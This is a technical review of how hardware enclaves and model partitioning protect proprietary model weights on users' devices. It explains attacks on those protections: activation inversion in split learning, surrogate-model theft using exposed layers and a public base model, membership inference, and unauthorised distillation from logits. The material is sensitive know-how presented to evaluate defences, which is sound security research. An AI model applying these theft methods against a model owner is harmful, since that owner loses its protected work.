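# Protecting AI model weights with hardware enclaves on users' devices

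## Why put a proprietary model on a customer's device, and who might copy it?

Hardware-protected deployment runs a company's proprietary AI model on a customer's machine without giving the customer a usable copy. It relies on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a region of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The model owner is the party whose model needs protection, usually the company that trained it. The device owner is the person or organisation that controls the machine and, in these designs, is considered a possible thief.

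A thief would want the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A large language model has billions of them, and producing good ones takes computing infrastructure and data that few organisations have. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, share it, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models' answers.

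### Exposed data or an exposed model

That arrangement works poorly for customers whose data is not allowed to leave the building. A hospital that wants a model to write in the style of its own case notes has to upload those notes as training examples. If the company ships the model to the hospital instead, the notes stay there, but the weights are on a machine the company does not control. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dilemma with a design in which an enclave on the customer's device guards a large model while a smaller one learns from it.

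Google now offers its Gemini models for installation in customers' own data centres. CIO Dive quotes the company as saying that customers previously had to choose whether to "adopt modern AI or protect their data". NVIDIA, whose chips run these installations, names the public sector, healthcare and finance as the fields where data rules had kept customers away. Dell, which sells the servers, says the model and data are encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. These are sales announcements, so they are better evidence of demand than of security. They also concern new data-centre hardware, which has much more built-in protection than a workstation or a phone.

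*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) had described the problem for phones years earlier. Its reasons for moving a model onto the device included speed, offline use and privacy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 publications and found that about half of the proposed defences address model theft, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers. Some of those defences have probably never been tested by a determined independent attacker.

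### Two compromises without special hardware

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) divide the model into two parts in *Offsite-Tuning*. The owner leaves a few layers intact as an "adapter" and compresses the rest into a weaker "emulator", mainly by dropping layers. The customer receives both, trains the adapter on private data with the emulator standing in for the rest of the model, and sends the adapter back. The owner then inserts it into the full model. The emulator must be good enough to guide the adapter's training but too weak for anyone to want to use it in place of the full model.

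With offsite-tuning, the owner's finished model scores only slightly higher than the tuned emulator a customer can keep. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on eight benchmarks for OPT-1.3B, a small open model: 42.5 untuned, 49.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.0 after offsite-tuning. A customer who keeps the tuned emulator and returns nothing has a model that scores 46.6, which is 2.4 points below the owner's. The paper's proposed compression method widens that gap to 4.8 points. *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises another objection, which is that the finished model stays on the owner's server, so the customer has to send prompts there.

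Split training divides the model between the customer and a server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In the more private one, the customer runs the first few layers and the last few, and the server runs the large middle section. The customer sends activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, but never the text itself. During training, the two sides also exchange gradients, the signals used to adjust each layer.

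Unfortunately, the activations reveal most of the customer's text. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, studied a server that follows the protocol but tries to recover that text. Fine-tuning moves weights only a short distance from their starting values, which the server has. The server can therefore train an inversion model on its own copy of the early layers and use it to turn the customer's activations back into words. On a word-overlap measure where 100 is a perfect match, the reconstructions from LLaMA2-7B scored 92.6 for programming instructions, 96.0 for school mathematics problems and 99.6 for news text containing names and dates. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, recovered both prompts and answers from a split model in ordinary use, without gradients.

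Customers can add noise to the activations. Shen and colleagues report a 62% gain in measured privacy with a 1% loss of accuracy on one sentiment task, but Chen and colleagues trained their attack on noisy activations and still reconstructed private text despite the defences they tried. Even if the noise worked, the customer would still need the server for every answer. An enclave on the customer's machine would remove that need.

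### What an enclave provides

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry reference, defines an enclave as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use, or change the code. Unauthorised parties may include other applications, the operating system, administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. The last group is the one that matters when the customer owns the machine.

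The processor isolates the enclave by blocking outside software from reading its memory. Most enclaves also encrypt that memory, so someone who reads the memory chips directly gets ciphertext. Attestation lets the model owner tell a real enclave from a program imitating one; without it, neither measure would help. The hardware produces a signed proof of which code is running in the enclave, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. The model owner releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights, only after checking this proof remotely.

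Most phones already contain an enclave, for instance to protect the face template that unlocks the screen, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. The main kinds differ in how much they enclose:

- Intel SGX encloses part of a single application, and Mohanty and colleagues built their prototype on it.
- Arm TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor and its memory into a Normal world for the everyday operating system and a Secure world for trusted programs.
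- Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA each enclose a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with an operating system of its own.
- GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the graphics processor, where models do most of their arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 and its Blackwell chips support it.

A machine of the last kind could in principle hold the whole model. Mohanty and colleagues note that such GPUs are not yet common on the devices they consider, and processor enclaves are slow and often short of memory. Their design therefore offloads the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU that the device owner can inspect.

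### Seeing the weights and seeing the answers

Someone with white-box access to a model can read its weights and intermediate values, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The output may be finished text or logits, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting them to probabilities.

Mohanty and colleagues measured how much the weights help an attacker build a surrogate model, a copy intended to match the original's performance. The original was Llama 3.2 3B, an open model standing in for a proprietary one, and the attacker had 1,000 labelled examples from SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The surrogate reached 92.4% accuracy when it started from the true weights, and 67.4% when it started from random weights with only the architecture known. They label the second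 attack black-box, although as they describe it the attacker trains only on the labelled examples and never queries the protected model. The 67.4% figure therefore doesn't show how accurate a surrogate could become if the attacker also collected the model's answers.

Collecting answers is the basis of distillation, the training of one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's skill. The standard training loss, which Mohanty and colleagues adopt, has two terms:

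L = α · CE(y, softmax(s)) + β · KL(softmax(t/τ), softmax(s/τ))

Here s and t are the student's and the teacher's logits, y is the correct answer, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when the student's whole distribution resembles the teacher's. The temperature τ is set above 1 to flatten both distributions, so that unlikely answers count more in the comparison. The coefficients α and β weight the two terms.

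Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", the correct next word is "cup", and the vocabulary has only four words.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| mug | 4 | 25.9% | 32.8% |
| bowl | 2 | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| hammer | −3 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Suppose one student produces exactly the teacher's logits and another swaps the scores for "mug" and "hammer". Both give "cup" 70.5%, so their cross-entropy on the label is the same, 0.35. At τ = 2, however, the divergence from the teacher is 0 for the first student and 1.11 for the second. The teacher's scores, unlike the label, show that a mug is nearly as good as a cup and a hammer is absurd. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, each with a score at every position in the text, so logits are excellent teaching material for any student,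 permitted or not.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the schemes that hide weights from the GPU work on a few parts of them. The embedding table W_emb has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A "one-hot" vector h has a 1 in the chosen token's position and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying h by W_emb picks out that token's row. A text of n tokens becomes an n × d matrix x.

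This matrix passes through a stack of blocks, each with two main components. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies x by three weight matrices to get Q = xW_q, K = xW_k and V = xW_v, and then computes

u = softmax(QKᵀ/√k) V W_o

where k is a scaling constant. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each other one, the softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the result is a mixture of the rows of V, which W_o maps back to d columns. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. With v as its input, it computes z = (SiLU(vW_1) ∘ vW_3) W_2, where SiLU is a simple non-linear function and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. After each component the block adds the component's input back to its output.

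Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Llama and Qwen models divide each token's row by its root mean square, √((1/d) Σ xⱼ²), and multiply each column by a learned scale γ. After the last block, the output layer W_cls turns each row of d numbers into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The large matrices in the blocks contain most of the weights and account for most of the computation. A GPU computes these matrix products very quickly, but using one for them creates the security problem.

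### What the device owner can do

Cloud customers usually want an enclave to protect them from whoever runs the machine. On a customer's device, the enclave instead protects the model's provider from the customer. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running AI agents on Arm devices, states that users trust their own device and its ordinary operating system, but the model's provider does not.

Mohanty and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to everything outside the enclave, including any weights on the GPU, and a well-labelled dataset for the model's task. VanNostrand and colleagues assume that the user controls the operating system, memory and storage, and treat any secret that is ever unencrypted there as compromised. Their attacker can also return false results when the program inside the enclave requests a service from the operating system. It is also sensible to assume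 that the attacker knows everything about the protocol except its secret values, since the designs are public.

A customer who owns the device is a stronger attacker than one who uses a cloud service. The owner has a legitimate reason to query the model and can choose an input, watch what passes between the enclave and the GPU, change one token and try again. A cloud provider can notice a suspicious pattern of queries and close the account, but on a device without a network connection, queries go unmonitored unless the enclave counts them.

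Both papers assume the enclave is secure. VanNostrand and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. The Confidential Computing Consortium, by contrast, expects enclaves to withstand someone who reads out the memory chips or taps the connections between components, and excludes only long or invasive work on the processor itself. The difference may not matter in practice for a server in a guarded building, but a device's owner can work on the machine for as long as an attack takes.

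### Secret weights and controlled distillation

A model owner may want to keep the weights secret and to prevent anyone from training a student from the model without permission. Papers in this field often treat these two goals as one. *SpliTEE* (2026), which concerns models on a provider's server, distinguishes them. It considers the weights easy to keep secret there, because the user receives only text, and it declares attempts to work out the model from its answers out of scope.

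DistilLock aims to make the teacher model produce correct logits only when the enclave authorises the input, and to leave an attacker who can read everything on the GPU no better off than one with black-box access. Someone who copies the files from the disk but has no working enclave should get neither the weights nor a usable teacher.

If the weights leak, the model owner loses control over distillation, because anyone who has them can compute logits at will. Keeping the weights secret does not guarantee that control, because authorised customers still receive correct logits, the service they bought, on GPUs they control. They can use the same logits to train a second student as easily as the first.

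## Why not run the whole model inside the enclave?

The most direct way to keep the weights from the device owner is full shielding, in which the enclave runs the entire model. The disk stores the weights in encrypted form, the enclave decrypts them in its own memory, and only the model's answers leave the enclave. The GPU never receives the weights, so they don't need to be obfuscated. If the enclave is secure, the device owner has only black-box access to the model.

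In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) treat running the whole model inside the enclave as the upper bound on security for designs that keep only part of it there. To measure how much protection this gives, they trained surrogate models as an attacker would, with queries limited to less than 1% of the size of the original training data. The surrogates were 4.24 times as accurate when the weights were exposed as when the whole model was shielded.

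That result assumes an enclave that returns only a label, such as "cat", and no scores. To defend this assumption, Zhang and colleagues checked 24 Android apps and found that all of them returned only labels. A teacher model for distillation has to release its logits, so black-box access to a fully shielded teacher would help an attacker more than it did in these experiments.

Full shielding also gives some protection to the training data. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Hiding the weights lowered the attacker's success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, two image classifiers. In three of the 18 settings, the attacker did better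 without the weights. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them, so those three cases probably reflect a poorly trained attack.

### Too little memory

A single matrix can be too large for an enclave on an ordinary device. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives figures for LLaMA-3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The last feed-forward matrix in each block, W_2 above, has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or 58.7 million weights. It takes up 112 MB in the two-byte bfloat16 format and 224 MB as 32-bit integers, which the masking schemes in the paper require. TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 MB of protected memory and SGX on a client machine has about 128 MB, so the integer version fits in neither.

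A program that runs the whole model inside the enclave has no need for 32-bit integers and can store the weights more compactly. The model has 32 blocks with three feed-forward matrices of this size in each, which gives the following totals:

| Format | One matrix | All 96 feed-forward matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | 224 MB | 21 GB |
| bfloat16 | 112 MB | 10.5 GB |
| 8-bit | 56 MB | 5.25 GB |

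Even at 8 bits, one matrix nearly fills the largest of those TrustZone allocations. The complete 8-bit model takes 7.9 GB, according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running language models in TrustZone.

The limits exist because these enclaves were designed for small jobs such as storing keys. TrustZone can protect only a handful of memory regions, eight in the hardware Wang and colleagues describe, and each has to be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Manufacturers usually fix the regions when the device starts and make them just large enough for those jobs. Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little memory for the other apps on a phone. Reserving it on demand is slow, because the operating system first has to move other data out of the way. On a development board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues,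 2026) measured 6.44 seconds to allocate an unbroken 8 GB, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

Servers have much more protected memory than users' devices. Newer server versions of SGX have gigabytes of it, as do Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and Saini and colleagues accept that such enclaves can hold large language models. Abdollahi and colleagues note that Intel has deprecated SGX on end-user devices, so client SGX has little future.

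A small enclave could also work through a large model in pieces. VanNostrand and colleagues proposed this in 2019, when programs in OP-TEE, a common TrustZone operating system, had roughly 7 MB of memory each. Their enclave would decrypt one layer, compute its output, discard the weights and fetch the next layer. If a layer was too large, the enclave would process a few neurons at a time.

Reloading the weights on every pass is tolerable for an image classifier, which needs one pass through the layers per picture. A language model needs a pass for every token it generates. The flash storage on the *TZ-LLM* test board delivers about 2 GB per second, so rereading 8 GB of weights would take around 4 seconds per token. Keeping the encrypted weights in ordinary memory would avoid the rereading, but they would still have to be decrypted for each token, and decrypting the full model took 0.9 seconds.

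### Slow arithmetic and the 50-times figure

More memory would not make the processor faster. Saini and colleagues timed multiplication by that one LLaMA matrix inside an SGX enclave on a server processor. It took more than 70 milliseconds per block, or over 2 seconds per token for all 32 blocks, not counting the other matrices. Their code used one thread and modular integer arithmetic, so a program written to run the whole model inside the enclave should be faster.

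Wang and colleagues found the arithmetic slow even with llama.cpp, a popular and well-optimised program. An 8-bit Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt using only the processor's ordinary cores. The same chip has a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for matrix arithmetic that many phones also contain. The NPU made reading the prompt 12.5 times faster but generating the answer only 1.3 times faster.

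The difference comes from how many tokens the model processes at once. It reads a 512-token prompt all together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory 512 times. When it writes an answer, it processes one token at a time, which isn't enough work to keep the accelerator busy. A teacher scoring finished training texts also processes many tokens together, so distillation slows down most without an accelerator.

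Papers in this field often say that running a whole model inside an enclave slows it by up to 50 times. Zhang and colleagues repeat this figure, citing *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018). *Slalom* compared an SGX enclave on an Intel Core i7-6700, a desktop processor, with an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card, using the image classifiers VGG16, MobileNet and several ResNets. It reported that the GPU's throughput was *at least* 50 times the enclave's, but the later papers give 50 times as the maximum.

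The comparison is also between a GPU and a single processor thread, and the GPU would be much faster even without an enclave. SGX widened the gap in two ways. Tramèr and Boneh got no noticeable speed-up from using more threads inside the enclave, and VGG16, at around 500 MB, was several times larger than the 128 MB of protected memory, so the processor had to keep moving encrypted data in and out. The figure therefore mostly reflects the slowdown from giving up a GPU on a 2010s desktop and is little guide to the slowdown from isolation itself.

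The ratio is different on newer and smaller hardware. Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of computation for Llama 3.1 8B to process a 128-token prompt on a processor in TrustZone, about 15 times the 1.94 seconds it took on the same board's unprotected NPU. Purely cryptographic methods don't avoid the slowdown. Tramèr and Boneh put the throughput of Gazelle, a system that computes on encrypted data, at no more than a thousandth of their enclave's.

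### Enclaves that include the accelerator

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) addresses the memory limit. It protects memory in small pages, which the system can assign to an enclave and take back as needed. Arm calls these enclaves realms. Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in a realm, from a 9 MB version of AlexNet to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Running the models in a realm took 17% to 22% more instructions than running them in an ordinary virtual machine, largely because events such as timer interrupts pass through an extra layer of software.

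No chip with CCA existed at the time, so the experiment ran on Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not model caches or memory delays. According to the paper, the figures don't predict the slowdown on real hardware. Neither side of the comparison used an accelerator, so the 22% is an early estimate of the overhead of isolation on a processor. Using that processor instead of a GPU would add a further slowdown. Arm (2025) listed memory encryption and device assignment among the features needed for initial deployments. Device assignment would allow a realm to include an accelerator.

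*ASGARD*, which Moon, Kim and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, did this on a chip already on sale, the Rockchip RK3588S. It uses a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and decides which memory each virtual machine can access. This hypervisor extends one that Google had already developed for Android. It gives a protected virtual machine sole control of the NPU, stops other devices from reading that machine's memory, and resets the NPU before anything else uses it.

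MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, ran 2.01% slower under *ASGARD* than on the unprotected NPU. It ran 4.33 times as fast as in Moon and colleagues' simulation of ShadowNet, which sends obfuscated layers to an accelerator outside the enclave. Most of the remaining overhead comes from operations the NPU doesn't support. These require it to interrupt the processor, and execution has to leave the enclave because the untrusted operating system handles interrupts. Moon and colleagues grouped these operations, which reduced the exits in a small text decoder from 38 to 20 and its overhead from 33.9% to 3.3%.

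None of the six models tested in *ASGARD* was more than about 6% slower after this change. However, the enclave had only 512 MB of memory and the text models received 16 tokens, so the result may not carry over to large language models. *ASGARD* also protects only against software attacks, which is a serious gap when the possible thief has physical possession of the device.

*TZ-LLM* applies the same idea to language models, with TrustZone as the enclave. Its designers had to solve two problems:

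- **Memory.** A model's layers always run in the same order, so the system can tell which weights it will need next. It claims protected memory, reads the encrypted weights and decrypts them while the NPU is still working on earlier layers.
- **Sharing the NPU.** The ordinary driver has about 60,000 lines of code, too much to trust inside an enclave. Wang and colleagues left it outside to handle scheduling and power, and wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines that launches the protected jobs from inside.

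The tests covered four models, from TinyLlama-1.1B to Llama-3-8B, on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. On three benchmarks of everyday phone tasks, the first token arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later than in an unprotected system that also loads the model from flash, and generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead before the first token reached 8.5 times for short prompts. With 512-token prompts it was 13.0% to 18.9%, because most of the loading happens while the NPU is computing.

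*FlexServe*, by Wu and colleagues, instead uses a small monitor to hide individual memory pages from the operating system, so the protected memory doesn't have to be one unbroken region. Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this method; in their tests, the extra address translation slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst for as long as the protection was on. *FlexServe* switches the protection off when no protected model is running. On a NanoPC-T6 board, it produced the first token 10.05 times faster on average than a plain TrustZone design without the NPU, while other applications kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

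*FlexServe* assumes that secure boot guarantees an uncompromised operating system at startup and that the attacker breaks into it only afterwards. A device owner who sets out to steal the model is harder to defend against. Both TrustZone designs leave physical attacks out of scope, and TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so anyone who read the memory chips could find the weights in usable form.

### Where confidential GPUs are available

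Full shielding with a GPU is already practical in data centres. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware for its confidential-container software, names the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. The RTX PRO 6000 is the closest of these to an ordinary graphics card, but NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* describes it as a passively cooled card with 96 GB of memory for round-the-clock use in data centres. The list includes no consumer cards. Some may still support shielding, since the list covers only one product, but a model owner can't count on finding it in a customer's laptop or gaming PC.

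On these GPUs, the slowdown depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without protection on one server with eight B200s. Well-tuned systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they report the bad results alongside the good ones and explain the difference in some detail.

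Protection hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. It slows communication, because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU. Handing over one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates the generation of a token, handing over about 181 pieces of work per token. When the program sent them one by one, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without. When it recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single job, the factor fell to 1.04.

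Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange. A student model small enough to train on one GPU would avoid this slowdown.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on a rented cloud machine with a single H100. The machine produced 17.7% more tokens per second for Mistral-7B without protection than with it, and 21.1% more for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Protection also made the first token take 21.8% longer to arrive for Mistral and 27.8% longer for Qwen. They recommend setting aside 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. Untuned software could explain much of the difference from the B200 results, but they did not profile the system, and the two studies used different chips and models. Neither study tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

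Phones and small devices are further behind. *TZ-LLM* reported in late 2025 that mobile devices had no hardware for confidential virtual machines, and Wu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that existing devices still leave the NPU outside the secure world. The protected NPUs described above are research prototypes on development boards. Because the chips on those boards needed no modification, the prototypes show that the obstacle is partly software and product decisions.

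Whether weight obfuscation is worth considering therefore depends on the customer's hardware. A hospital that can buy and house a server with a confidential GPU could run the entire teacher model in protected memory, losing between a few percent and about a fifth of its speed. The main reason for weight obfuscation is that the fast processor is outside the enclave, and this will no longer be true if workstations, laptops and phones gain accelerators that an enclave can include. Some model owners might still keep obfuscation as a second barrier in case the hardware has a flaw. But machines already in use will take years to replace, and on those machines a model owner who wants GPU speed has to run at least some of the computation outside the enclave.

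## Is it enough to hide only part of the model?

The simplest way to use a GPU outside the enclave is partitioning. The enclave keeps the layers that the model owner considers most revealing, and the GPU gets the rest unencrypted. The enclave then needs little memory and does little arithmetic. Partitioning protects the model only if the exposed layers help a thief no more than the model's answers would.

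### Choosing what to hide

Most research on partitioning concerns image classifiers. Their first layers respond to general features, such as colours, while the last ones are specific to the task, such as recognising a particular face. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) put the last layers in TrustZone to stop membership inference. Earlier work had found that the output layer reveals the most about the training data. On a development board with 16 MB of protected memory, hiding just the output layer reduced the attacker to guessing and added about 3% to processor time. Mo and colleagues did not test whether someone could copy the model.

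Serdab, another design from 2020, keeps the first layers in the enclave instead. Their outputs retain the most information about the user's input, so this choice makes sense when the goal is to keep the input secret. That reason doesn't apply on a customer's own device, where the input already belongs to the customer.

Magnitude hides the weights with the largest absolute values from every layer in the enclave, by default 1% of the total. SOTER keeps a random fifth of the layers in the enclave and multiplies the others by a secret number. ShadowNet keeps only the non-linear functions there, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions have no weights to steal, so ShadowNet's security depends on how well it obfuscates the other layers.

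### Stealing a partitioned model

Zhang and colleagues tested all five designs in a paper presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attacker had something that the original tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude left out, a public base model. This is an openly available model from which the owner fine-tuned the proprietary one. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the architecture from the exposed layers and the answers, then downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
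2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model. The hidden layers keep their public values.
3. The attacker asks the protected model to label some pictures, fewer than 1% of the number in the original training set, and trains the combined model on the results.

The attacker can also use the finished surrogate for membership inference, because its scores behave much like the hidden scores of the original. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on three classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16_BN, each trained on four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces. The table gives the attacker's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy an attacker reaches without using any exposed weights.

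| Design | Kept in the enclave | Model theft | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear functions | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, non-linear functions | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

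The 4.24 quoted earlier for an unprotected model comes from the paper's summary. None of the five designs came close to the security of full shielding. ShadowNet was no better than no protection, because the attacker recovered 95% of the obfuscated weights. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with more experiments and found multiples of 3.85 to 4.56 for model theft, against 4.57 for an unprotected model.

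These multiples are large partly because the baseline is so low. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16_BN surrogate built without exposed weights scored 14.6%, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing. *SPOILER* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.4% for a similar attack on the same model and dataset. Both attackers started from a public model and had about 1% of the data, so the difference probably comes from how well they trained the surrogate.

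The attack still succeeds when measured against the stronger baseline. Kang and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and dataset, with three layers hidden for both Serdab and DarkneTZ. The accuracies they list give these averages:

| What the attacker sees | Surrogate's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 83.2% |
| Weights exposed by Serdab | 80.7% |
| Weights exposed by Magnitude | 78.5% |
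| Weights exposed by DarkneTZ | 67.1% |
| No private weights | 41.9% |

By this measure, the attacker does 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as the baseline. The paper's summary gives 1.45 to 1.66, but those figures do not match the ratios calculated from the accuracies it lists. With either set of figures, the attacker gets most of the model's advantage under Serdab and Magnitude, and more than half of it under DarkneTZ.

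### Why the hidden layers are easy to replace

When Zhang and colleagues tested DarkneTZ on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, it hid only the last layer, which left the attacker little to work out. That layer multiplies 512 numbers by a 512 × 100 matrix to score 100 classes, so it has about 51,000 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, or less than half a percent. The attacker is limited to labels for less than 1% as many pictures as the 50,000 in the training set, which means fewer than 500 labels, or five per class.

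With those few labels, the attacker's model reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the original and 15.4% for a surrogate built without the exposed weights. The exposed layers had already been trained on private data to turn each picture into 512 numbers that separate the classes well. The attacker therefore needed only a few labelled examples of each class to find out which region of the 512-dimensional space belonged to it.

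If the owner hides the first layers, an attacker can replace them with the first layers of the public base model. Those layers detect the same general features, and fine-tuning changes them only a little. When the first four layers of the same ResNet18 were hidden, the surrogate model reached 78.0% accuracy.

Hiding more layers eventually works, but the owner can't tell in advance how many to hide. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation had to move into the enclave before theft became as hard as with full shielding. Hiding layers from the last one backwards took 82% on average, while hiding layers from the first one forwards, random layers or large weights took 91% to 95%. For AlexNet, hiding from the last layer backwards took 100% of the computation on CIFAR-10 and 39% on STL-10. An owner would have to simulate the attack for every model and dataset, and would usually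 still need to run most of the computation in the enclave, where it is slow.

For membership inference, hiding the last layers required only 16.5% on average. Mo and colleagues' choice was therefore reasonable for the attack they had in mind, but relying on it against theft would be a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that the owner trains the whole model on private data before dividing it. Training adjusts every layer, so any layer the owner exposes contains something learned from that data.

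### Dividing the model before training

TEESlice, the design Zhang and colleagues propose, separates the private part of the model before training instead of after. It takes a public model as a fixed backbone, attaches small private networks called slices, and trains only the slices on private data. At deployment the enclave holds all the slices, and the GPU holds only public weights that the attacker could have downloaded anyway.

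The slices have to be small enough for an enclave. Each one takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its result at most two layers further along. It is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies. Training starts with many slices and gives each an importance factor that scales its output. TEESlice then repeatedly deletes the slices with the lowest factors and retrains the others, but stops deleting whenever accuracy falls more than 1% below the original model's. On average, the enclave ends up doing 4.95% of the computation.

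The surrogate's accuracy against TEESlice averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline. In one case, VGG16_BN on CIFAR-10, it was twice the baseline, and in several others it was below it. TEESlice exposes no private weights, so the differences probably come from the different starting architectures in the two attacks. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. Kang and colleagues' accuracies for TEESlice average 42.3%, almost the same as their baseline of 41.9%.

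The protected models lost 0.34% of their accuracy on average. This excludes AlexNet, whose replacement was mostly better because its ResNet18 backbone is a stronger network. But ResNet18's own accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, a noticeable loss for an owner whose product competes on accuracy.

Even when the GPU holds only public weights, a device owner who could read a slice's inputs and outputs could use them to train a copy of the slice. The enclave therefore adds a secret random mask to the values it sends to the GPU and removes the mask's effect from the result. This works only for linear operations, so the enclave also has to compute the backbone's non-linear functions.

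As a result, data crosses between the enclave and the GPU many times per picture. On a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 and an NVIDIA GTX 1080, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 pictures per second. This was on average 18 times as fast as full shielding, but unprotected models on the GPU were 1.4 to 12 times as fast as TEESlice. The slices took 40% of the time, data transfer 36% and the non-linear functions 21%. The GPU's work took less than 3%, so a faster graphics card would hardly increase the speed.

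Kang and colleagues criticise TEESlice for these crossings. In their design, data goes only from the GPU to the enclave, so the two can work in parallel. They also reward the exposed backbone for errors during training, so that it gives wrong answers on its own while the combined model learns to give correct ones. The resulting surrogates scored only 5.1% on average. This figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can discard the exposed weights, start from the public model and reach the 41.9% baseline.

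Both designs also require the owner to plan for protection before training. *Amulet (2025)*, which describes a rival approach, cites the careful architecture work and extra training as significant obstacles to designs that split a model into a large and a small part. An owner with a finished model would have to build a new, protected version.

### Adapters for language models

Language models need less new architecture, because a common way of fine-tuning them already separates the private part. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then computes

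y = xW + xAB

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights. An adapter made of a 4,096 × 8 matrix A and an 8 × 4,096 matrix B has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. If W comes from a public model, the GPU can hold it without protection while the enclave holds A and B.

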